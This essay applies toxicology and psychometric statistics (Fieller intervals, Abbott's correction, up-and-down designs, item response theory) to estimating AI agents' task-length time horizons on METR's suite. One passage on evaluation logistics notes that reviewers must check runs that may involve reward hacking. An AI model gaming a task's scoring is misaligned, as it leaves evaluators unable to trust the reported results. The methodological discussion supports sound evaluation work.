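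METR's bootstrap takes its interval from the spread of refitted horizons. If the refitted heights and slopes varied normally, with a standard error of 0.15 for the slope, the middle 95% of horizons in the example would run from about 4.3 to 1,700 hours. This is much closer to Fieller's interval than to the delta method's, so the classical objection to METR's intervals is mild. The bootstrap works less well as g approaches 1. With a standard error of 0.21, about one resample in 40 has a curve that rises with task length and puts the horizon on the wrong side of the data. Percentiles can't represent these resamples sensibly, so the analyst has to decide how to handle them.

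*Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) reanalyses some small data sets that show how far the methods can diverge. Each has five doses, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale, and five animals per dose.

| Deaths at the five doses | Delta | Fieller | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | −1.66 to 0.44 | −3.36 to 0.75 | −2.63 to 0.49 |
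| 2, 2, 4, 3, 5 | −2.49 to 0.45 | below 0.59 or above 62.76 | −12.34 to 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 4 | −1.86 to 0.95 | every dose | −11.59 to 1.65 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −3.33 to 0.44 | below 0.16 or above 6.42 | below 0.01 or above 24.80 |

The delta method gives a tidy interval every time, even when deaths barely depend on the dose.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, a rate called its coverage. Early simulations suggested that the delta and Fieller methods had similar coverage. *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data* (Sitter and Wu, 1993) compared the two methods in theory and in a larger simulation, and found Fieller intervals generally better.

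E and colleagues simulated 18 combinations of design and sample size, with 1,000 data sets for each. They excluded data sets with a non-significant slope or with too few doses that killed some but not all of the animals. In the remaining data sets, Fieller intervals tended to contain the true LD50 more often than their stated confidence level, and were usually the longest. The delta and likelihood-ratio intervals sometimes contained it less often than their stated level, especially in small samples. The intervals became more similar in length as sample size increased.

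Fieller's method looked much worse when they put the excluded data sets back in, mostly because they counted a miss whenever the slope was not significant. They did this even when Fieller's set contained every possible dose, and therefore the true LD50. They recommend their own method, based on Fisher's fiducial argument, which always gives a finite interval. In the design with the most non-significant slopes, this interval contained the true LD50 in all 122 data sets with such slopes. This seems to support using finite intervals when the true LD50 is within the range of tested doses, as it was in all six of their designs. However, a saturated task suite may have no tasks as long as the agent's horizon.

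In *Small Sample LD50 Confidence Intervals Using Saddlepoint Approximations*, Chapman and colleagues used an approximation that is more accurate for small samples, which generally gave their intervals better coverage than Fieller and likelihood-ratio intervals. For a suite of 228 tasks, though, the correlations between runs probably matter more than the quality of the approximation.

### When there is no upper limit

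For a saturated suite, an interval with no upper end is often the right answer. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks at every length up to 30 hours, the results are compatible with a horizon of a week, a horizon of a year, or a success rate that never falls to 50%. Any finite upper limit would have to come from an assumption. More generally, whatever limit an evaluator picks, a slope close enough to zero would put the true horizon beyond it while leaving the results on the existing tasks practically unchanged. So a method that always gives a finite interval can't have 95% coverage in every case.

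E and colleagues report that Sitter and Wu think it unreasonable to make inferences about the LD50 when the slope is not significant. They advise the experimenter to reconsider what the LD50 means or to test other doses. For an evaluator, testing other doses means using longer tasks. Until those exist, the evaluator could still report the lower limit, which in the example with a standard error of 0.21 gives a horizon of at least 3.8 hours.

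However, a Fieller interval can be finite even if the agent's success rate never fell to 50% at any length METR tested. For example, if an agent passed nearly all one-minute tasks and 65% of the longest ones, its slope would be clearly different from zero and g would be small. The upper limit would be finite only because the model extends the fitted log-odds in a straight line past the longest task. Fieller's method accounts for uncertainty in the slope, but it assumes that the log-odds are linear.

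The reader who recovered METR's trend by local regression used a confidence set that doesn't assume a straight line. The method tests each task length on a fine grid and keeps it in the set unless the regression rejects a 50% success rate at that length. Fieller's method uses the same reasoning, but here each test uses only tasks near the length being tested. Because the method gives no single best estimate, the reader used the median of the set.

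Excluding a length from a set like this takes many tasks. If an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks around some length, it takes about 43 independent tasks to reject a 50% success rate at the usual significance level. On METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would drop to 35% at about 34 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more, so the set for Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have no upper limit. Barry's work for METR suggests the same problem. When Barry added noise to the task lengths, the local regression for Opus 4.6 sometimes never crossed 50%, so Barry reported no noise-adjusted 50% horizon for that method.

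### Failures on trivial tasks

Strong agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve handles this poorly. Barry demonstrated the problem for METR by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success and refitting the curve for Opus 4.6. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

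This happens because a few failures on short tasks are enough to make the fitted curve shallower, which affects a strong agent's horizons in the same way as the regularization mistake. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, and the new horizons imply a slope between 0.9 and 1 instead of 0.6. Opus 4.6 was the only agent whose 50% horizon fell substantially.

Entomologists faced a similar problem, because some insects die during an experiment whether or not anyone sprays them. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, gave his name to the usual correction, though Finney found that two other researchers had used it a year earlier. Suppose a share C of the insects would die anyway, and the poison independently kills a share P of the rest. Total mortality is then

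P′ = C + P(1 − C)

and solving for P gives Abbott's formula:

P = (P′ − C) / (1 − C)

With failure in place of death, C is the background failure rate. The success rate becomes (1 − C) times what the ordinary curve predicts, so it levels off at 1 − C however short the task is. Barry's 99.5% cap, or reliability ceiling, is the same correction with C set to 0.005. The ceiling also limits how much a surprising failure can lower the log-likelihood. If the ordinary curve predicts 99.9999% success, a failure lowers it by 13.8 without the ceiling and by 5.3 with it.

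Finney worked out how much less the low doses should count once there is natural mortality. Their weight is multiplied by

P / (P + C/(1 − C))

If an agent has a background failure rate of 0.5%, tasks that it would fail 1% of the time because of length alone keep two-thirds of their weight, while those it would fail 0.1% of the time keep only a sixth. Most failures on the easier tasks would be background failures, which reveal little about the effect of length.

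For Opus 4.6, the ceiling lowered the 50% horizon only to 11.2 hours, a small part of the drop to 9 hours seen with Barry's altered data. One likely reason is that the alteration also removed genuine failures, since even under the steeper curve the agent would fail around 2% of ten-minute tasks. Another is that failures on tasks slightly longer than 30 seconds probably mattered more, because Barry found that leaving out all the single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less changed horizons by less than 10%. Barry's experiment is better read as an upper bound on the effect of careless failures than as an estimate.

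The other possible reason is that 0.995 is the wrong ceiling. Barry did not consider the exact value carefully and took it from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 failed about 2% of its runs on tasks of up to four minutes, so its background failure rate could be higher than 0.5%.

Finney estimated C along with the curve, using both the untreated insects and those that received low doses. In one test of derris root, an insecticide, on grain beetles, 21 of 129 untreated beetles (16.3%) were affected. The joint fit put C at 17.0%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Finney's estimate of the relative potency of two roots was almost the same as in an earlier analysis of the same data, but its standard error on the logarithmic scale rose from 0.042 to 0.052, because the earlier analysis had not fully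 allowed for natural mortality. An evaluator who estimated C for each agent should likewise expect a wider interval. METR has no zero-length tasks, so its single-step tasks are the closest equivalent to untreated insects.

Psychologists who study perception call the same quantity the lapse rate. A subject who sees a bright flash perfectly well may still press the wrong button. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* describes the standard curve, which has a guess rate γ at the bottom and a lapse rate λ that sets the top. If F(x) is the underlying curve, the chance of a correct response is

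ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

When guessing never succeeds, γ is zero and this is Abbott's correction again. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) avoids the bias from lapses by fitting curves with a method that the version published in 2001 calls constrained maximum likelihood. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that when researchers estimate only the threshold and assume values for the other parameters, a wrong value can bias the threshold by an unknown amount. The warning applies equally to a ceiling fixed at 0.995 and to a slope that an evaluator fixes in advance.

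A background rate also makes "50%" ambiguous. It could mean the length at which the agent succeeds half the time overall, or the length at which the underlying curve, without background failures, crosses 50%. *The PROBIT Procedure*, a manual for the standard statistics program SAS, gives an example in which the background response rate is 10%, so an overall response of 50% corresponds to only 44% on the underlying curve. At a slope of 0.6, a 10% background failure rate would make the overall horizon 31% shorter than the underlying one. At a rate of 0.5%, the difference is under 2%, so the ambiguity would matter mainly if a suite contained many broken tasks.

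### Averaging without a curve

Toxicologists also have methods that do not fit a curve at all. The best known is the Spearman–Kärber method, which estimates the average log tolerance directly. If 30% of animals die at one dose and 50% at the next, 20% must have tolerances somewhere between the two, and the method places them all at the midpoint. With log doses x₁, x₂ and so on, and mortality rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the estimate is

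m = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2

This is also the median if the tolerances are symmetrically distributed. The method assumes no particular curve, so it might seem an attractive way to settle arguments about METR's curve. Finney quotes a calculation in which its variance is only about 2% larger than that of a probit analysis. But he calls the comparison misleading, because it holds only if the doses range from no deaths to 100%, and an experimenter who knows roughly where the LD50 lies would do better to concentrate on doses near it.

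A strong agent's results do not cover that range. Suppose an agent has these success rates:

| Task length | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 45% |

The method requires data on where the remaining 45% of successes would turn into failures. If success dropped to zero at 64 hours, the estimated horizon would be 6.1 hours. If it stayed at 45% until 64 hours and dropped to zero at 256, the estimate would be 11.4 hours. If it stayed at 45% until 256 hours and dropped to zero at 1,024, the estimate would be 21 hours. The estimate therefore depends on the missing tasks, even though success clearly passes through 50% between 4 and 16 hours.

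The trimmed Spearman–Kärber method, which Hamilton, Russo and Thurston published in 1977, cuts an equal share off both ends of the tolerance distribution and averages the rest. For the agent in the table, the smallest possible trim is 45%, which leaves only the middle 10% of the distribution. The resulting estimate is 11.3 hours, the same as linear interpolation between the results at 4 and 16 hours, and results at other lengths do not affect it. If the agent had solved 55% of the 16-hour tasks, no trim would have been large enough to produce an estimate.

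Trimming works well for steep curves. In the example data in Gama's *Trimmed Spearman-Karber method, as per Hamilton and EPA*, which is software documentation, mortality rises from about 5% to 100% between two neighbouring concentrations, the higher only about one and a half times the lower. The curve for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 is much shallower. The agent succeeds 95% of the time on five-minute tasks, and its success rate does not fall to 5% until tasks are about 1,600 hours long. Even a 20% trim would need tasks of about 120 hours, four times as long as the longest in Time Horizon 1.1.

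## The case for choosing task lengths by design

Each of these analyses works poorly for strong agents because the suite has too few tasks long enough to make those agents fail. A toxicologist would blame the design of the experiment before the analysis. Experimenters have known since the 1940s how to choose each dose based on the results so far, so that most of the animals get doses whose outcome is uncertain. METR runs every agent six times on every task, including tasks that the agent is almost certain to pass. The argument for choosing task lengths by design is that most of those runs give METR very little information.

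### What one run can teach

Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information. The information from independent observations adds up, and the variance of the final estimate is roughly one divided by the total. If the evaluator already knows the slope β, a run on a task with success rate p adds

β² p(1 − p)

to the information about the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The table shows how quickly that falls as success becomes more certain.

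| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Runs needed to match one run at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 12.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is in the bottom row on tasks of up to four minutes, which make up more than a third of METR's runs. Hearing tests have the same problem. According to laboratory notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, an experimenter who tests a wide range of volumes can waste a large share of the effort on sounds that are clearly audible or clearly inaudible.

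The waste matters less for agents than it would for mice, because an agent's curve is shallower. With Trevan's slope of about 7 for cocaine, testing a mouse at half the median lethal dose yields only 3% as much information as testing it at the median. With a slope of 0.6, a task half as long as the agent's 50% horizon yields 96% as much as one at the horizon. Even a one-hour task yields 60% as much as a 12-hour one, so an evaluator can choose a length far from the best one and lose little information. The least informative runs are also the cheapest. Dropping every task of up to four minutes would remove a third of METR's runs but probably much less than a third of its costs.

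### The up-and-down method

Dixon and Mood published the best-known remedy in 1948. It came from wartime research on explosives, in which engineers dropped a weight on a sample and recorded whether it exploded. The tester picks a starting height and a step size, then lowers the weight one step after an explosion and raises it one step otherwise. For agents, the equivalent is to pick a longer task after a success and a shorter one after a failure.

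Suppose an evaluator starts at one hour, changes the length by a factor of four each time, and uses a new task for every run.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Dixon and Mood's estimate uses whichever outcome is rarer, here failure. The four failures came at 16, 16, 4 and 64 hours, which have a geometric mean of 16 hours. The formula then moves down half a step, giving an estimate of 8 hours. Seven of the ten runs fell at 4 or 16 hours, on either side of the estimate, because failures become more likely as tasks get longer, and each failure makes the next task shorter. However, the tenth run needs a 64-hour task, and the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours.

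Neyer Software, which sells programs for this kind of testing, advises starting at the population mean and making the step equal to the standard deviation. For an agent with a slope of 0.6, one standard deviation is a factor of about 17. Two steps up from 42 minutes would be 200 hours, so an evaluator would have to use smaller steps. This may not matter much, because *The up-and-down method for small samples* (Dixon, 1965) presented a modified version whose average error hardly depends on the starting level or the spacing.

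A more serious worry is that the usual theory behind confidence intervals doesn't automatically apply, because each level depends on the earlier results. *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (Christensen and Novik, 2026) tested this by simulating 100,000 up-and-down experiments for each of several designs. The statistic behind Fieller's interval behaved as the theory predicts with 100 trials, and matched it reasonably well with only 30. Changing the step size did not change the quantity the experiments estimated.

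Christensen and Novik criticized a rival procedure that an evaluator could easily reinvent. In the United Nations' recommended tests, the operator lowers the stimulus until six trials in a row produce no explosion, and the stopping point determines the material's "limiting stimulus". They simulated the friction test on one material under two readings of its instructions. The test classified the material as sensitive 76.6% of the time with the default set of loads and 87.6% of the time with every intermediate load included.

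METR runs each task six times, but the longest tasks that an agent passes all six times would be an unreliable measure of its ability. An agent with an 80% success rate passes six independent attempts in a row about a quarter of the time. If the evaluator worked down from long tasks and stopped at the first perfect score, trying more lengths would give the agent more chances of a lucky perfect score on a long task, so the result would depend partly on how many lengths the evaluator tried.

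### The regulators' version

*Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), also called Test Guideline 425, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives exact rules for an up-and-down test of a chemical, usually on rats. The first animal gets a dose one step below the best guess of the LD50, or 175 milligrams per kilogram of body weight if there is no basis for a guess. The laboratory usually waits 48 hours before dosing the next animal, multiplying the dose by 3.2 if the previous animal survived and dividing it by 3.2 if it died.

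The laboratory stops if three animals in a row survive the highest permitted dose, or if six in a row alternately live and die. Otherwise it tests at least four more animals after the first reversal, which is the first time an animal's outcome differs from the previous animal's. It then stops as soon as the results favour the current estimate strongly enough over higher and lower ones. Four to six animals after the reversal are usually enough, and the whole test uses at most 15. The older LD50 test used at least 30 animals until a 1987 revision lowered the minimum to 20.

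Part of the saving comes from not measuring the slope. Unless the laboratory has a better figure, the guideline assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm of the dose, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.5 on the scale used here for agents. With that slope, 15 animals tested near the median would locate the LD50 to within about a factor of two. That is precise enough to assign chemicals to hazard classes with boundaries at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram.

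It would not be good enough for agents. With a slope of 0.6, 15 runs on 15 different tasks, all exactly at the 50% horizon, would leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of more than five in either direction. Reducing that to a factor of two would take about 90 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The OECD warns that on shallow curves the estimate has a large error and can be biased towards the starting dose.

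The guideline includes a shorter limit test for chemicals that are probably not very toxic. The laboratory gives up to five animals the same high dose, usually 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, and concludes that the LD50 is above that dose if three survive. An evaluator could similarly test whether an agent passes three out of five tasks of a worrying length. But an agent whose horizon is only half that length, with a slope of 0.6, would pass the test 31% of the time. Five results can separate a harmless chemical from a dangerous one because most poisons have steep dose-response curves.

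### Aiming at 80% instead of 50%

The up-and-down rule settles where success and failure are equally likely. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, described rules that settle elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator moves to longer tasks only after three successes in a row, and to shorter ones after any failure. The sequence balances where three successes in a row are as likely as not:

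p³ = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.794

With a slope of 0.6, the length at which an agent succeeds 79.4% of the time is only about 7% longer than its 80% horizon. Requiring two successes targets 70.7%, and requiring four targets 84.1%. Brown (1996) lists eight rules of this kind, some of which use more complicated sequences to reach targets in between, such as 75%. Higher targets need more runs, with an average of 2.42 per move for the three-success rule and 3.14 for the four-success rule. The successes should also come from different tasks, because three successes on a task that the agent always solves provide little more information than one.

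A biased-coin design can target exactly 80% success. The evaluator moves to a shorter task after every failure but to a longer one after only a quarter of successes, chosen at random. At 80% success, the chance of moving to a longer task is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as the chance of moving to a shorter one. Christensen and Novik considered this design as a replacement for limiting stimuli, because people who handle explosives care about doses much safer than the median.

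Neither kind of rule is practical for very high success rates. To target 99%, Levitt's approach would need 69 successes in a row before each move to a longer task, and a move in either direction would take about 50 runs on average.

### Where optimal designs put the runs

An up-and-down sequence is easy to follow, but it uses runs to move between task lengths. An evaluator who already knew the curve could calculate the best lengths directly. Those lengths depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

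A D-optimal design estimates the height and slope of the curve together as precisely as possible. (The D stands for the determinant of the information matrix, and a larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region.) For a logit curve, the best design puts half of the runs at log-odds of +c and half at −c. The determinant is then proportional to

[c p(1 − p)]²

where p is the success rate at +c. This is largest when c(2p − 1) = 1, which gives c = 1.54 and success rates of 82% and 18%. Points further out would fix the slope better if each run were equally informative, but runs become less informative near certainty.

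The table shows the best designs for four purposes. The lengths are for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| What to estimate | Success rates to test at | Task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Height and slope together | half at 82%, half at 18% | 55 minutes and 157 hours |
| 50% horizon only | all at 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon only | all at 80% | about 70 minutes |
| 99% horizon only | 76% of runs at 92%, 24% at 8% | 13 minutes and about 650 hours |

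The most efficient design for estimating the 50% horizon puts every run at that length, so the evaluator would have to know the horizon already. If the agent passes 65% of the 12-hour tasks, the horizon must be longer than 12 hours, but the evaluator can't tell how much longer from results at one length without knowing the slope of the success curve. The D-optimal design also estimates the slope. It needs about 1.7 times as many runs to estimate the 50% horizon equally well, but 100 independent results would reduce g, which determines whether Fieller's interval is finite, to about 0.11.

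The design for the 99% horizon tests only at task lengths closer to the middle of the success curve and extrapolates, because each run at the 99% horizon yields too little information. This takes fewer than half as many runs as testing at the 99% horizon directly, but it works only if the logit curve matches how success changes with task length.

The 80% row is encouraging for METR because a run at 80% success yields about two-thirds as much information as one at 50%, and the suite already has tasks of around 70 minutes, which are much cheaper to make than 12-hour tasks. The D-optimal design is impractical because half of its tasks would each take a person about a month of full-time work.

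### Learning the curve during the test

Since the best lengths depend on the unknown curve, statisticians developed designs that estimate the curve as they go. In 1985, Wu proposed refitting the curve after every trial and running the next trial at the current estimate of the target. Neyer's 1994 method first searches for a range that contains both outcomes. Once a failure has occurred at a lower level than some success (or the reverse, depending on what counts as a response), the slope of the curve can be estimated, and the method runs each later trial at the level that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. Christensen and Novik note that no one has formally proved that the usual large-sample theory holds for Neyer's method.

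Psychologists developed Bayesian versions. In QUEST, published in 1983, the experimenter starts with a probability distribution for the threshold, assumes a slope, updates the distribution after each response, and tests next at the most probable threshold. The psi method, published in 1999, also treats the slope as unknown. A computer calculates how much a response at each possible level would reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope on average, then picks the level with the largest reduction.

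An evaluator could base the starting distribution, or prior, on the horizons of earlier agents, since a new model's horizon is unlikely to differ from its predecessor's by a factor of ten. But METR also uses its estimates to measure the growth trend. If a prior based on that trend pulls each new estimate towards the trend, growth will look steadier than it is. It is safer to use the prior only for choosing tasks and leave it out of the final estimate.

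### Adaptive tests of language models

Adaptive tests are common in education. A computer chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far and on question difficulties estimated from earlier candidates' answers using item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the idea to language models. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models, then tested six other models at many stages of their training, always picking the question with the highest Fisher information.

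On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this gave steadier and more valid scores than random selection with fifty times fewer questions. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the results with 100 questions show where the gains came from:

| Method | Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored by ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
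| Adaptive questions, scored by ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from accounting for question difficulty, which doesn't require an adaptive test. Choosing questions adaptively mainly made the scores less noisy. It also allowed the test to stop once the scores were precise enough, which took from about 20 questions to more than 80.

The savings for agents are smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta, using 574 past runs of a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method estimated the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for random questions. A simpler adaptive method, which summarizes the agent by a single ability, had an error of 1.37, but it was worse than random selection with 50 questions or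 fewer.

Meta nevertheless deployed a fixed subset of questions, spread evenly over the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the subset's error was 1.40 points, and the questions could run in parallel, as the system was built to run them. I think this is the most useful precedent for METR, because She and Lin had an adaptive method that was clearly more accurate and still found it too awkward to use.

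In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested 30 combinations of a model and its supporting software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They first predicted each combination's ability from how its two parts had done separately, which was as good as having results from about 10 random tasks. But after roughly 40 tasks, random selection caught up with the adaptive methods.

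These methods all save effort in reproducing the full benchmark's result, but some selection methods have a different aim. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes ways to find an agent's failures quickly. When a language model chose a fifth of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 failed 91.7% of them, compared with 64.5% of randomly chosen tasks. This helps developers find bugs, but it is a poor way to estimate a horizon. Runs with an 8% success rate yield only about a third as much information as runs with a 35% success rate, and a naive analysis that ignored how the tasks were chosen would badly underestimate the agent. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns more generally that adaptively chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark, so the score needs a suitable correction and sometimes well-calibrated historical data.

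### Why METR can't just turn a dial

Adaptive designs reduce the number of agent runs needed, but METR is short of tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, put the cost of the human timings for HCAST between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost even more. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At those prices, $100,000 spent on human timings would pay for at least 200 evaluations.

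METR already runs its whole suite, so choosing tasks from it adaptively can't remove the uncertainty caused by having so few long tasks. For Opus 4.6, an up-and-down test with small steps would soon use up the tasks near the horizon, and the evaluator would have to wait for new tasks or rerun old ones, which doesn't add new tasks to the sample. Hofmann and colleagues describe a related limit. If no earlier model has solved a set of questions, the fitted difficulties don't show which are merely hard and which are nearly impossible, and a model better than all its predecessors will quickly end up with exactly those questions.

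Waiting for each result before choosing the next task would also slow an evaluation down. METR says that its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take only about a day, because they can run in parallel, but that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice, partly because infrastructure breaks and people have to review runs that may involve reward hacking. In an up-and-down test, someone would have to settle whether each suspicious success was genuine before choosing the next task. Toxicologists accept a similar delay, which can stretch a test with 15 rats to a month, because it spares animals, but there is no similar need to spare an agent's runs.

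Giving each agent different tasks would also make agents harder to compare, because luck in the choice of tasks would no longer cancel out. For the two agents in the earlier example, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable ratio between their horizons would rise from about 1.6 to 2.7. A design that slightly improved each agent's estimate could therefore make the ranking less certain.

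Testing in batches avoids most of these problems. METR could first run a new agent on perhaps 30 tasks spread over all lengths, fit a curve, and then run the agent on every task where the curve predicts a success rate between 10% and 90%. For an agent like Opus 4.6, the second batch would contain every task longer than about 18 minutes. The tasks within each batch could run in parallel, and agents of similar strength would still be tested on mostly the same tasks. METR could keep a random sample of short tasks to check for background failures. The estimate would barely become more precise, but METR would have fewer runs to review and could spend the time saved on long tasks.

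### Which tasks to build next

Design theory is more useful for deciding what to add to the suite. The following table continues the 12-hour example used for Fieller's interval, with a standard error of 0.08 for the slope. It shows how much new tasks of different lengths would reduce the variance of the logarithm of the 50% horizon, counting one independent result per task. In the last column, the total length of the new tasks is fixed at 240 hours, as a rough measure of the cost of timing humans on them.

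| Length of new tasks | Reduction from 20 tasks | Reduction from 240 hours of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 5% | 22% (160 tasks) |
| 6 hours | 23% | 37% (40 tasks) |
| 12 hours | 33% | 33% (20 tasks) |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% (10 tasks) |
| 48 hours | 44% | 17% (5 tasks) |

If every task costs the same, METR should build tasks several times longer than the horizon. Agents usually fail them, so each result is a little less informative, but their lengths are far from those of the existing tasks, which helps to estimate the slope. If cost is proportional to length, tasks about half as long as the horizon give the most information for the money. The actual costs probably fall between these two cases, since Rein considers building tasks more expensive than timing them, and METR often estimates the length of long tasks instead of timing anyone. I lean towards the longer tasks, also because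 the calculation assumes that the logit curve is correct, and only tasks beyond the horizon can show whether success really falls to 50% at the estimated horizon. Agents also improve fast enough that a six-hour task may soon be too easy.

Automated task-building could change these costs. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write programs with hidden security flaws for other agents to find and repair. After each batch, they estimated the agents' abilities, found the ability level at which the existing tasks were least informative, and built new tasks for that level. Starting from 150 tasks, they reached their precision target with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when they built tasks at random. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because the target uses the same measure that guided the building. In a fairer test, on models that had not been used in building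 the tasks, estimating abilities to a set accuracy took 140 tasks when they were chosen adaptively from the finished collection and 181 when they were chosen at random.

SecProbe places tasks on a scale of difficulty, so METR would still need to measure how long the tasks take humans and check that they resemble real work. Security experts accepted 92% of the SecProbe tasks they reviewed, but the median program had only about 1,000 lines of code, and a multi-day task would usually involve much more.

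An evaluator can also screen draft tasks before running any agent on them. Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of untested tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference solutions. They measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 50%. Their predictions scored 84% on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72% for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. On SWE-bench Pro, without any results from that benchmark, their best method scored 70% and the baseline 57%. These predictions are accurate enough to discard drafts that are obviously too easy before paying anyone to time them.

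## The case for separating difficulty from length

A task's length doesn't cause an agent to fail the way a dose of poison causes an animal to die. Renaming files and tracing a rare crash might each take a person an hour, but most agents would find the crash much harder. On this view, length is only a proxy for the real dose, which is the task's difficulty for AI, and evaluators should model both length and difficulty.

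METR's own researchers accept much of this. In a comparison of curves for METR (2026), Barry called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. Kwa reported in a note on limitations for METR (2026) that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. An hour of human work evidently means something different in each field. The disagreement is over whether modelling difficulty separately would change software agents' horizons enough to matter. Barry thought such models were relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside METR's intervals.

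### Two agents and three tasks

Item-response theory, which adaptive exams rely on, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the same answers. In the simplest version, the odds of success are the ability divided by the difficulty. Suppose two agents attempt three tasks, each of which takes a person an hour:

| One-hour task | Difficulty | Agent A (ability 1) | Agent B (ability 4) |
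|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spreadsheet | 1/16 | 94% | 98% |
| Add a feature to a website | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Track down a rare crash | 16 | 6% | 20% |

The evaluator observes only the success rates and must infer the abilities and difficulties from them. Doubling all five numbers would leave every prediction unchanged, so the evaluator sets the difficulty of the website task to 1 and finds the values of the other four that make the results most likely. Agent B's odds of success are four times agent A's on every task, so the evaluator could predict B's success rate on the crash task even if B had never attempted it. A's odds on that task are 1 to 16, so B's should be 4 to 16, which is a 20% success rate.

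Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

This is the Rasch model, where a is the logarithm of the agent's ability and d is the logarithm of the task's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that the model is special because an agent's total score is enough to estimate its ability, and because the comparison between two agents does not depend on which tasks they attempted.

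Real agents don't fit the pattern perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6's advantage over other agents is larger on optimization problems than on other tasks, and no single ability number can represent that.

A common extension multiplies a − d by a number for each task, called its discrimination. A task with high discrimination separates strong agents sharply from weak ones. If a faulty scoring program passes and fails agents almost at random on a task, that task's discrimination is close to zero. METR's success curve has nearly the same form, but it uses length in place of difficulty, and its multiplier (the slope β) varies by agent instead of by task.

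### Typical and marginal success

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model with task discriminations to METR's results. In this model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part that rises linearly with the logarithm of its length and a random part that length does not explain. Moss expresses the random part as time, so a ten-minute task that is as hard for AI as an average 50-minute task has an equivalent length of 50 minutes. A task whose random part is one standard deviation above average has an equivalent length about 4.7 times its actual length, and at two standard deviations it is about 22 times.

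Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability over release dates, which fitted almost equally well but gave different forecasts. The average predicted date for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with one kind of accelerating growth. With a trend that levels off, agents almost never reached that horizon in the forecasts.

Moss's more controversial result concerned 80% horizons. When tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean either typical success, which is the agent's success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length, or marginal success, which is the agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length.

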